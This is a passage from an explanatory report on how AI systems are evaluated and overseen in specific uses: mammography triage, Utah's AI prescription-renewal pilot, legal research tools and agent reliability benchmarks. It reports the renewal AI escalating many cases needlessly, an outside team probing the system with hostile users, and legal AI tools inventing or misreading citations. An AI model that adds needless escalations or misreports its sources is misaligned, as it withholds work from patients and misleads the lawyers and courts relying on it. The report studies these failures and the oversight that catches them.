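A rise in missed cancers is much harder to see. A typical site in PRAIM screened about 2,000 women a month and found 12 or 13 cancers. If a fault caused the AI to wrongly clear 10% of cancers instead of 2%, the site would find about one fewer a month. Chance alone moves the monthly count by three or four, so the fault could take years to show up in the detection rate.

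An audit sample would do little better at a single site. In PRAIM, radiologists found one cancer in about every 5,800 examinations tagged normal. If radiologists at a site like this read a tenth of the cleared examinations, they would find a missed cancer about once every four years. Even if the miss rate rose fivefold, they would find little more than one a year. Programmes could pool audits from many sites, or keep full reading at some sites with the tag hidden, but neither would help much to detect a fault confined to one clinic's machine. Vara's announcements mention no audit of cleared examinations.

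The American radiologists also wanted the physicians who interpret the images to monitor the algorithms, possibly with the help of trusted outside registries. Vara sells the AI and also supplies ATMON, the system that triggers a return to full reading when the AI appears unreliable. Vara has seven years of case-by-case data and probably knows better than anyone how its AI fails. A screening programme should still ask to see the limits ATMON uses, and have someone without a stake in the product check them against the cancer registry.

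For now, radiologists still read mammograms in most programmes. The certificate permits autonomous triage across Europe, but each country's guidelines determine whether a programme may use it. Muff does not expect programmes to adopt it immediately. In Germany, where Vara does much of its business, the binding national guideline in force during PRAIM required two radiologists to read every examination.

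## Prescription renewals in Utah

Vara has not said how many missed cancers its assessors were willing to accept. Utah has published much more about how it plans to reduce doctors' review of an AI system's decisions, including the number of cases at each stage. In a pilot it announced in January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals for about 190 drugs. At first, a doctor must approve every renewal. Later, doctors review renewals only after the AI has issued them, and eventually they review only a sample.

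State rules normally leave decisions about prescription renewals to licensed professionals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive such rules if the relevant regulator agrees. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each agreement covers one named company, one product and one defined set of tasks, and is not an endorsement. This is close to pure use-by-use approval. Doctronic's system is based on a large language model (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026), so the pilot bears more directly on the sceptics' worries than Waymo's cars or Vara's image reader do.

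### What the AI may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title, describes the steps for renewing a prescription. Patients prove their identity and photograph the label of their current medicine. The system reads the drug and dose, then checks them against Surescripts, a service that holds records of dispensed prescriptions. A chatbot asks what the drug is for and whether it works, and also asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health.

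If everything fits the guidelines, the AI recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the answers conflict or the case looks complicated, it sends the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor.

When Doctronic applied, its main evidence was a company study of 500 urgent-care cases, in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time and its leading diagnosis matched 81% of the time. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* quotes a state spokesperson who gave a match rate of more than 99% for prescription recommendations, apparently from the same study. But urgent care deals mostly with new complaints, whereas a renewal depends on whether an existing treatment is still right. When doctors began reviewing actual renewals, they agreed with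 the AI less often.

### Three stages of review

The signed agreement sets out three stages.

| Stage | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

News reports describe the plan differently. Axios, citing Politico, reports that doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Fortune (2026) also reports 250 per category, followed by checks on 10% of later interactions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* says the 10% sample is part of stage two.

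According to the state's FAQ, the first conflict arose from a rule change. The pilot originally needed 250 cases in total to advance. Now each group of medications advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions within that group, and only if the office approves. The FAQ doesn't define the groups. If they are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, which include cardiovascular drugs and blood thinners, doctors will have to review at least 2,250 prescriptions before all the groups can leave stage one.

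Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal in stage two and a sample starting in stage three. A letter the state sent in April 2026 describes the same sequence, and the FAQ mentions no change to it.

The pilot was still in stage one when Fierce Healthcare reported on it seven months into the partnership. Doctors were approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, though press coverage often calls the system autonomous. The agreement's first term ran until October 2026, and the office has to decide on any extension.

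### The first five months

In May 2026 the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review those recommendations agreed with 91% of them. In the other 9%, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the doctor wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second doctor reviewed these cases and usually thought the renewal could go ahead. At least one of the two doctors agreed with the AI in 97% of the recommended renewals. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a favourable post on the results, highlights this figure.

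The AI escalated the remaining 28% of cases. Reviewers found 69% of these escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious. These percentages correspond to roughly the following counts per 1,000 requests.

| Result | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| AI recommends renewal, only the second doctor agrees | 43 |
| AI recommends renewal, neither doctor agrees | 22 |
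| AI escalates, doctor agrees | 193 |
| AI escalates, doctor finds this overly cautious | 87 |

All three reports of the results give percentages but not the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The number matters because the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of recommended renewals that neither doctor would approve is about 7.6% if the 97% came from 100 renewals, and about 4% if it came from 1,000.

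The 22 cases matter most in deciding whether to remove review, because in stage two these renewals would go straight to the pharmacy. They are not necessarily dangerous, since a doctor may want a blood test that turns out to be normal. The 87 overly cautious escalations take up patients' and doctors' time, but a doctor still sees those cases.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, whose employer benefits when they agree with its product, though they may still have been scrupulous. The state has started an independent evaluation, according to *Healthcare AI*, its slides for the Medical Licensing Board, but neither the slides nor Fierce Healthcare's report gives any findings from it. Earlier, an outside team tried to make the system misbehave and found possible weaknesses when users were deliberately hostile. The office concluded that the safeguards greatly limit the risk to typical users.

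### How a second doctor changes the figure

The second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, not the 91% that the first had approved. This step could therefore raise the rate of agreement but never lower it.

As a rough calculation, suppose two doctors had each read every recommended renewal and each had objected to 9%. The published figures imply that both would have objected to the same 3%. At least one of them would then have objected to 9 + 9 − 3 = 15%, and both would have approved the other 85%. The same medical opinions can therefore produce an agreement rate of 85% if both doctors must approve, 91% if only one doctor reviews each renewal, or 97% if approval from either doctor is enough.

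On these assumptions, the doctors would agree with each other about 88% of the time, which is close to their 91% agreement with the AI. This fits what the state told the Board, that reviewers agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. The similarity counts in the AI's favour, because no system can agree consistently with doctors who disagree among themselves.

The second doctor objected to about a third of the renewals a colleague had questioned. If the objections were random differences of opinion, that share would have been about 9%. Some of these renewals probably lacked information that a careful doctor would want, although the second doctor may also have been influenced by knowing that a colleague had objected.

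Utah has chosen the strictest way of counting for its later pilots in which AI can start a treatment, such as one for mild acne. In their first stage, two independent doctors must both approve every prescription.

### Agreement as a reference standard

Doctronic's agreement measures the AI against "physician decision-making patterns", which shows whether the AI makes the same decisions a doctor would, including any mistaken ones.

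Shared mistakes are a particular risk because the doctors judge each renewal on the information the AI has gathered. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists what the pharmacy record may leave out, including recent blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and hospital notes showing that another doctor has stopped the drug. For example, a patient who takes metformin for diabetes might answer every question honestly without knowing that their kidneys have recently begun to fail. If the AI recommends renewal and the doctor agrees, the result is recorded as a correct decision, even though a doctor who had seen the latest blood test might have stopped the drug.

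The memorandum recommends against making up-to-date records compulsory, though it acknowledges that they are most useful in managing long-term illness, the pilot's purpose. Instead, Doctronic must encourage patients to share their records or take a free telehealth appointment, and record why they refuse. The office argues that a strict rule would exclude many people who have no regular doctor and hold the AI to a standard that doctors often don't meet in ordinary practice. In many clinics, a covering doctor approves refills from a queue with little individual review.

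That is a reasonable argument about what patients would get without the AI, but it also makes agreement with doctors weaker evidence. If doctors usually approve routine refills quickly, an AI can match them without being good at spotting the few patients whose treatment should change.

To find out whether patients do well, researchers would have to follow them, for example by comparing gaps in medication, side effects and hospital visits between people who used the AI and similar people who renewed through a clinic. The state plans to track adherence, safety and costs, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). But about three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that most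 outcome measures would come in later phases. The decision to end review before prescriptions are issued will therefore rest mainly on agreement.

At that point the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in the disputed cases as minor to moderate at worst. This is reassuring about obvious, immediate harm, but a patient who stays on the wrong dose for months may never connect a later illness with the renewal.

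### What 250 cases can show

If doctors find no serious error in the first 250 renewals, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate of serious errors is 1.2% by the 3/n rule. Doctronic's founders told Fortune that tens of thousands of patients could use the system in its first year. At a rate of 1.2%, 20,000 renewals would include 240 serious errors.

The original gate was weaker still, because it counted patients who went through the system, including those whose cases the AI escalated. If the AI escalated 28% of 250 cases, it had only 180 chances to recommend a bad renewal, and the limit rises to about 1.7%. The amended rule improves on this by counting filled prescriptions.

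With 190 drugs, 250 cases average little more than one per drug, and common drugs will make up most of the cases. A drug that accounts for one renewal in 500 has about a 60% chance of not appearing in the sample.

The other cases are still useful. If the AI misreads labels or confuses two patients, a prescription for any drug can reveal the fault, so all 250 cases count as evidence. But forgetting to ask about unusual bleeding matters far more for a patient on blood thinners than for one taking an antacid. There is even less evidence about drug interactions, since 190 drugs make almost 18,000 possible pairs.

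Counting by medication group solves part of this problem. Under the old rule, blood thinners could have moved to stage two because of a good record with antacids and cholesterol drugs. If the groups follow the agreement's classes, the blood-thinner class now needs 250 cases of its own, an average of 50 for each of its five drugs. The cardiovascular class has about 40 drugs, so its average is still only about six cases per drug.

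The gate also needs a rule, like the one in Dodge's factory plan, for what happens when doctors find errors. Doctronic's agreement lists measures, such as agreement with doctors and successful delivery to the pharmacy, but sets no pass marks for them, so the office has to judge whether the results are good enough.

Utah set more exact standards in a later pilot with Legion Health, whose AI renews psychiatric prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce requires the AI to reach more than 98% agreement with doctors on its first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's five-month results would fail the first test whether the state used the 91% or the 97% figure. That test is still less demanding than it looks, because Legion could pass with four disagreements in 250, which is compatible with a true disagreement rate of about 3.6%.

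Changes to the AI are another difficulty. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious escalations. That could spare many patients an unnecessary appointment. But the new approvals would come from the kinds of cases that the AI previously escalated, and earlier results provide little evidence of how well it handles those. As Pan and colleagues argue, a change like this calls for new tests. The agreement defines its stages by the number of patients, without tying that number to a version of the software.

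Stage two would provide much stronger evidence. If an unchanged system made no serious errors in renewals for all 1,250 patients in the first two stages, the upper limit would fall to 0.24%. However, doctors would find stage-two errors only after the prescription had gone out, so the pharmacist would be the last person able to stop one. In stage three, doctors would review at most a tenth of renewals, so they would never see most of the errors.

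### The Medical Board's call for suspension

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that every refill requires a clinical decision, since a doctor may need to adjust the dose, look for side effects or new interactions, and check that the drug still works. Without this review, patients could spend months or years on outdated treatment.

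The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch and that a licensed doctor was reviewing every renewal. They also pointed to monthly reports and their power to cancel the pilot. They invited the Board, which is advisory, to examine the data with them.

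The reply answers the charge that the AI was already acting alone well, but it answers the Board's main concern less well, because the plan is meant to remove the review that officials relied on to call the pilot safe. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2026) made a similar objection in May, warning that human review would become occasional instead of continuous. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the Board to press for strong safeguards and continued oversight by doctors.

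The criticism changed the pilot. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised concerns about particular drugs, and in its May memorandum the office proposed removing flecainide, a treatment for irregular heartbeat. It also proposed asking about bleeding before each renewal of three drugs that prevent blood clots, and requiring recent blood tests for some others. Flecainide and butalbital, a painkiller ingredient, have since come off the list. The critics found these hazards by reading the list of drugs and thinking about what could go wrong, much as Khlaaf recommends, whereas a count of 250 renewals might not have included any patients on flecainide.

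Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, took a more favourable view in a March commentary. Mello considered the safeguards meaningful and thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. But there was little evidence of how well the system worked and no plan for an independent evaluation. Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds Mello's concern that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for a check-up. Even if an AI renews a prescription correctly, it could lead the patient to miss that visit, and comparing renewal decisions would not reveal this.

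The state has since published results and begun an independent evaluation. It has also acted on Mello's concern about liability. Doctronic's terms of service had stated that the company could not be held liable for malpractice and had capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals in the pilot. Mello told Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) in June that courts had not worked out how to treat such a claim, mostly because nobody had asked them to.

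Mello also warned that a vendor may expand a system after it is introduced without facing the same scrutiny again. Doctronic's founders have already talked about adding injectable drugs and, eventually, new prescriptions for low-risk conditions. Starting an antibiotic is a different use from renewing a blood pressure tablet, so a good record with renewals would be weak evidence that the system can start antibiotics reliably.

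### The harm from missed medication

Doctronic argues for the pilot by saying that the present system also harms people. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that failure to take prescribed medicines causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting the prescription. The office's memorandum cites the same estimate of deaths. It also reports that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider and that new patients may wait weeks or months for an appointment.

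Waiting for a doctor can harm a patient who has run out of a blood pressure drug. An AI renewal should therefore sometimes be compared with no medicine at all, and a system that makes occasional mistakes could still leave patients better off. A rule that required near-perfect evidence before anyone used the AI would not account for the harm caused by delays.

The national figures don't show how much the pilot can help. Pavelle's 30% includes people who cannot afford their medicine, and a faster renewal won't lower the price. Others stop taking a drug because of side effects or because they feel well. Utah's pharmacists can already supply an emergency refill of many drugs without a doctor's approval, either for 30 days or in the amount last dispensed. These refills cover some of the gaps that the AI might otherwise fill.

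Stage one, in which doctors still review every renewal, already offers patients some of the benefit of faster access, because the AI can collect the history at any hour and leave the doctor a short decision. To justify ending that review, Doctronic would need to show how much longer patients wait because of it and how often the wait leaves them without medicine.

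## Legal research tools, where experts must grade the answers

Errors are much harder to count in AI legal research than in prescription renewals, even though companies sell legal research tools to one profession for one kind of work. A doctor reviewing a renewal decides only whether the patient should get the drug, while a lawyer reviewing a page of AI legal research has to judge every statement and whether each cited source supports what the page says.

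Most of the tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model, which writes an answer and cites them. Without those documents, a model may invent a case. Vendors argued that retrieval would prevent this kind of false output, usually called hallucination. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters, which owns the rival database Westlaw, said retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

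### The Stanford test of 2024

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested those claims with 202 questions that they registered publicly in advance. Eighty were general questions of law, some from bar exam preparation. Seventy concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false assumption that a good answer would correct.

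Graders with legal expertise first decided whether each answer was correct. If it was, they checked its citations. They called an answer grounded if its sources supported its main claims, misgrounded if the sources did not, and ungrounded if it cited nothing for them. An answer that the Constitution protects same-sex marriage is correct, but it is misgrounded if it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. The researchers counted any incorrect or misgrounded answer as a hallucination. Refusals and correct but ungrounded answers counted as incomplete.

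| Tool, spring 2024 | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | Just over 1 in 6 |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | About 20% | 62% | Just over 1 in 6 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | About 42% | 25% | 1 in 3 |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, but none came close to the reliability advertised. Ask Practical Law AI looks as safe as Lexis+ AI only because it answered so few questions. Among complete answers, Lexis+ AI was wrong about a fifth of the time, and both Thomson Reuters tools were wrong nearly half the time.

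The researchers chose the mix of questions, so these are not the error rates a working lawyer would have seen. But the tools were most accurate on the questions with false assumptions, so trick questions did not cause the poor results.

LexisNexis could still defend its slogan because its links led to real documents. Magesh and colleagues reply that a tool could meet that standard by citing *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question.

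### Invented sources and misread ones

Westlaw's tool gave the researchers an answer that misstated a real case, *Robers v. United States*. According to the answer, the Supreme Court had treated a lender's receipt of collateral as a return of part of the loan money, but the Court held the opposite. Another answer attributed the defendant's position to the court. The tool also produced the claim that Nebraska's highest court had reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

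Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a lawyer has to read and understand the source to notice the error. A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said the AI tools of both Westlaw and LexisNexis often cited cases that did not support the stated principle.

Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, sort citation errors from real court filings into five kinds:

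- a case that does not exist
- a real case name attached to another case's reference number
- a wrong page number
- a quotation that does not appear in the case
- a real case that does not support the claim

A database search can settle the first two, but the last needs a reader who understands the law. Even a source that says what the lawyer claims may be the wrong one to rely on, for example if it is a case that a higher court has since overruled. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that evaluators should also ask whether the source has authority in the right jurisdiction and on the right date.

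### Invented citations in court

In 2023 a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has since built a database of court decisions involving hallucinated material. By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334 cases from dozens of countries (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A separate British list, which includes suspected cases, reached 100 cases in October (Lee 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

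The number of cases may be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the fourth quarter through late November. He mostly credits better AI models and tools, and he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Part of the fall may come from delays in finding cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the database's total at 712 at the end of December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 figures from November's total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin seems to have added about 230 older cases after December, well above the difference of 86 between the first and third quarters of 2026.

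Models have not improved steadily either. Liu and colleagues gave 92 drafting prompts to eight generations of the default free ChatGPT model and looked up more than 8,000 citations. About a quarter of the early models' citations were invented or mismatched. The share fell to 1.23% in mid-2024 but had risen to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Later models may well have lowered it again, as Charlotin believes.

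The database can't supply an error rate for any tool, because nobody knows how many filings relied on AI without trouble. Hicks (2026) reports in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that most of the cases involve people representing themselves, and many of those people have no access to a specialised product. The database also counts only errors that a court noticed, so it overrepresents invented cases relative to misread ones.

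Charlotin's list includes specialised products. Two US cases from the last days of April 2026 name a LexisNexis product as the AI tool and involve ten invented precedents between them, and another names CoCounsel, Westlaw's newer assistant. These entries do not prove that the products invented the precedents, since the lawyers may have used other tools as well. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* reports that a federal appeals court also found errors that month in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, in *United States v. Farris*.

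### What is known about current tools

Newer products have largely replaced the ones the Stanford team tested. LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel in August 2025, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?*. Thomson Reuters now describes its product as "Fiduciary-Grade AI". Vaquill, a competitor, says it could find no independent retest commissioned by either company.

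The main comparison since then is a test published in October 2025 by Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems. It covered three specialised products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT, and lawyers working without AI. Graders scored answers to 200 questions for accuracy, supporting citations and clarity, without knowing who had written them. LawNext (2025) reports that all four AI systems beat the lawyers overall and that the systems' scores were within four points of one another. The lawyers did better in about a third of the question categories, especially those that required reconciling conflicting authorities, according to Legal Tech Monitor (2025).

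This is good evidence that some AI tools can research ordinary legal questions at least as well as the lawyers in the test, but the market leaders' results are missing. At least one major vendor took part and then kept its results private, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). LexisNexis had already withdrawn from most of an earlier Vals study, saying a product upgrade had made the results outdated. If vendors can withdraw after a test, the published scores will tend to come from those that did well.

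General models still have room to improve in law. As of late October 2026, the best model scored 75% on Vals AI's *Immigration Bench*, a set of 262 questions written by experts. Answers are graded against a marking scheme, so the missing 25% does not necessarily reflect false statements.

### Choosing what to count

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, show how much an error rate depends on whether it counts claims or whole answers. They examined eight systems, each combining a search method with a language model, on questions about the EU's data protection law and a national civil code. The best system used GPT-5. In its answers on data protection, 1.5% of claims lacked support, but 20% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, because an average answer made about 18 claims. For the worst system, the figures were 9.5% of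 claims and 48% of answers.

A vendor could truthfully advertise the 1.5%, but a lawyer who plans to paste the whole answer into a brief should care about the 20%. The models in the study are older than those now on sale, so the gap between the two figures matters more than the figures themselves. Das and colleagues also report a stricter count, limited to claims that the evidence contradicts. This count is hard to use because it comes to 16.6% for the same system's civil-law answers, twice the looser count, even though the looser count should include it.

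Experts also disagree about which answers are wrong. In the Stanford study, a fourth person regraded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades and reached the same verdict on 41 of them (85.4%). Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77, a respectable score for such work. Even so, the graders disagreed about one answer in seven, almost as often as Lexis+ AI hallucinated. Grading this consistent can refute a claim of "nearly zero", but it can't establish that a tool fails less than 1% of the time. For that, the graders would need a way to resolve their disagreements, and some legal questions have no settled answer.

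### Grading with another AI model

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators increasingly use a second AI model to judge the answers. The judge also makes mistakes, which can be large enough to make the resulting measurement unreliable.

Let p be the true failure rate, t the share of failures that the judge catches and f the share of good answers that it wrongly flags. The failure rate it reports is

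tp + f(1 − p)

Suppose a tool fails 2% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good answers:

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067

The judge reports 6.7%, more than three times the true rate. It would report 5% even for a tool that never failed.

If r is the reported rate, turning the formula round recovers the true one:

p = (r − f) / (t − f)

Here that gives 0.017 / 0.85, or 2%. But the result depends heavily on the estimate of f. If the evaluators believed that the judge wrongly flagged 4% of good answers, they would put the tool's failure rate at 3.1%, compared with 0.8% if they believed it flagged 6%.

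Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, build a certification test that allows for this uncertainty. Experts grade a small random sample, which the AI judge also grades, and the comparison gives estimates of t and f. The judge alone then grades a much larger set. Suppose the buyer will accept a failure rate of at most L. For a tool exactly at that limit, the judge would be expected to report

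a = f + (t − f)L

With L at 5% and the same judge, a is 9.25%. The tool passes only if its reported rate is below a by a margin that covers the play of chance. For 95% confidence the margin is

1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/N + L²t(1 − t)/n₁ + (1 − L)²f(1 − f)/n₀]

N is the number of answers that only the judge grades, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of bad and good answers in the experts' sample. The first term under the root accounts for chance variation in the large set. The other two account for uncertainty about t and f, which more AI grading does not reduce.

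The table applies the test to the tool that fails 2% of the time. The judge alone grades 10,000 answers, and the estimates of t and f happen to be exactly right.

| Answers graded by experts | Margin | Reported rate needed to pass | Result at 6.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 points | Below 5.4% | Fails |
| 1,000 | 1.3 points | Below 7.9% | Passes |

A sample of 100 would contain only about two bad answers for estimating t, and Feng and colleagues warn that their approximations may lose precision when failures are rare. Their simulations used 100 expert grades and 10,000 from the judge, but with a much looser limit of 25%.

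To give this tool an 80% chance of passing, the evaluators would need about 570 expert grades with the judge, or about 250 without it. The judge increases the number needed because nearly all the answers are good, so uncertainty about its false alarms outweighs the information it adds. Under Feng and colleagues' condition for when a judge helps, one that catches 90% of failures would help in this example only if it mistakenly flagged fewer than about one good answer in 200. At the 25% limit, the original judge would help to certify a tool that fails 15% of the time.

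Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, proposes using the AI's grades to supplement the experts' grades instead of replacing them. How many fewer expert grades are needed depends on how much of their variation the AI can predict. If it predicts 70%, a study that would otherwise need 200 expert reviews needs only 65, together with 2,000 AI ratings. The judge in the example predicts only about 23%, because failures are so rare. By Kim's formula, it would no longer add to the work and would modestly reduce the number of expert grades needed, from 250 to roughly 195.

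Both methods treat the experts' grades as the truth. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that tasks on which people disagree remain a problem, and law is clearly one of them. The judge's error rates may also change from one tool to the next. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) tested four AI judges on small samples of essays, safety tests and agent transcripts, and found that none was reliable across all of them. Trivial layout changes, such as extra blank lines, could alter a verdict. An evaluator who measured t and f on one company's answers should therefore measure them again before grading another company's.

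AI tools that check legal briefs can raise many false alarms. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from real briefs and had GPT-5 look for them with the help of search tools. It caught 84% of the planted errors but only 53% of the wrong page numbers. Its F1 score, which combines the share of errors caught with the share of warnings that are right, was 55%. This implies that around six in ten warnings were false. Some of the warnings counted as false may have been right, because the checker also found genuine mistakes in briefs that lawyers had filed before language models were available.

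### A failed use or an untested one

Supporters of judging AI one use at a time can fairly say that nobody did so here. The vendors marketed their tools as dependable without publishing a test, and they defined hallucination differently, even within Thomson Reuters. They also set few limits on how the tools could be used. The customers were a narrow group, but they could type in any question from any field of law, so "legal research" is no more precise a description of a use than "reading mammograms".

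The sceptics also have a good case. Retrieval limited which sources the model used, but the model could still misread them. Westlaw's 2024 tool, which appears to have run on GPT-4, confused a party's argument with a court's ruling despite its specialised database. The Vals results also support the sceptics, since ChatGPT scored within a few points of products made for legal research. Restricted access and rapid product replacement made testing harder. Thomson Reuters refused the Stanford team access to the Westlaw tool three times and granted it only after the first results came out. Within about a year of the final tests, both companies were selling or preparing a successor.

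Specialisation did not make the 2024 products as reliable as their vendors promised, and there is too little public evidence to say whether it has done so for the current ones. A fair test would start with a smaller task, such as finding the current filing deadline for one type of claim in one state, and would grade whole answers against sources that experts had agreed on beforehand.

Confirming that cited cases are real could stop needing a human sooner than the rest of the work, because a computer can look up whether a case exists and whether its name matches its reference. Hicks describes free tools for checking AI's work against court records. Routinely running this check should stop most invented cases before they reach a judge, though lawyers would still have to catch real cases that the AI misread.

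Courts and regulators have kept that duty in place. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). In October 2026 a federal court was reviewing filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them. Lawyers caught doing this often say they lacked time, as Liu and colleagues note, and opposing lawyers, court clerks and judges then have to do the checking.

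## AI agents in customer service and clinical audit

An AI agent in customer service can issue a refund or cancel a ticket while the customer is still on the line, and any mistake it makes takes effect if nobody reviews the action first. Legal research tools, by contrast, produce text for a lawyer to read, and a careful lawyer can catch the mistakes before anyone relies on them.

Two studies from 2026 measured how far agents built on general-purpose models could be trusted to work alone. Rabanser, Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton studied how agents fail across a range of tasks. Researchers at Scale AI studied a single job, auditing hospital records, and calculated how many of the agents' answers a person would still need to review.

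### Four dimensions of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues looked at how engineers judge reliability in aviation, nuclear power, carmaking and other fields where failures can kill people. They found the same four concerns in each:

- consistency: whether the system gets the same result when it repeats a task
- robustness: whether it keeps working when conditions change, for example when a tool fails or a customer words a request differently
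- predictability: whether its stated confidence shows when it is likely to be wrong
- safety: how often it breaks a rule, and how much harm follows

The researchers tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. In τ-bench, the agent works for an airline, where it talks to simulated customers, looks up their bookings, and makes changes or refunds under the airline's policies. GAIA tests general assistants, which have to browse the web, open files and combine what they find. The researchers used 165 GAIA questions.

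The Princeton team used only 26 of the airline benchmark's original 50 tasks because other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in the remaining 24. The faulty tasks had made agents look less predictable than they were, because an agent that was confident in a correct answer counted as overconfident if the key was wrong.

Each agent attempted every task five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the model's word choice, so any remaining variation came from sources such as rounding in the calculations and server load. They then reran the tasks with reworded instructions, with altered data formats, and with tools that failed 20% of the time. After finishing a task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. An older AI model, GPT-4o, read the records and judged whether the agent had broken any rules.

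### Repeating the same task

To measure consistency, take the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a given task and call it p. The score for that task is (2p − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all its tasks. If it succeeds in four runs out of five, p is 0.8 and the score is

(2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.6² = 0.36

| Successes in five runs | Score for the task |
|---|---|
| 5 or 0 | 1 |
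| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

The consistency measure is meant to be separate from accuracy, so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku*, a results page for the small 2024 model of that name, lists a consistency of 0.76 on the airline tasks. The model completed only 20.5% of them, but it mostly failed the same ones each time.

The score is useful for comparing equally accurate agents. Suppose one agent always handles nine kinds of request correctly and always fails on the tenth, while another has a 90% chance of success on every kind. Both are 90% accurate, but the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.64. An airline could send the tenth kind of request to its staff and let the first agent handle the rest, but it couldn't do this with the second agent, which can fail on any kind of request.

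An early preprint of the study miscalculated this measure. The formula overstated the variation between runs, so any task with mixed results got a score below zero, which the software then set to zero. An agent that succeeded at a task four times out of five got the same score as one that succeeded three times. In *New Paper*, an essay based on the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan put the agents' consistency between 30% and 75%. The corrected results, which also cover newer models, range from 55% to 87%.

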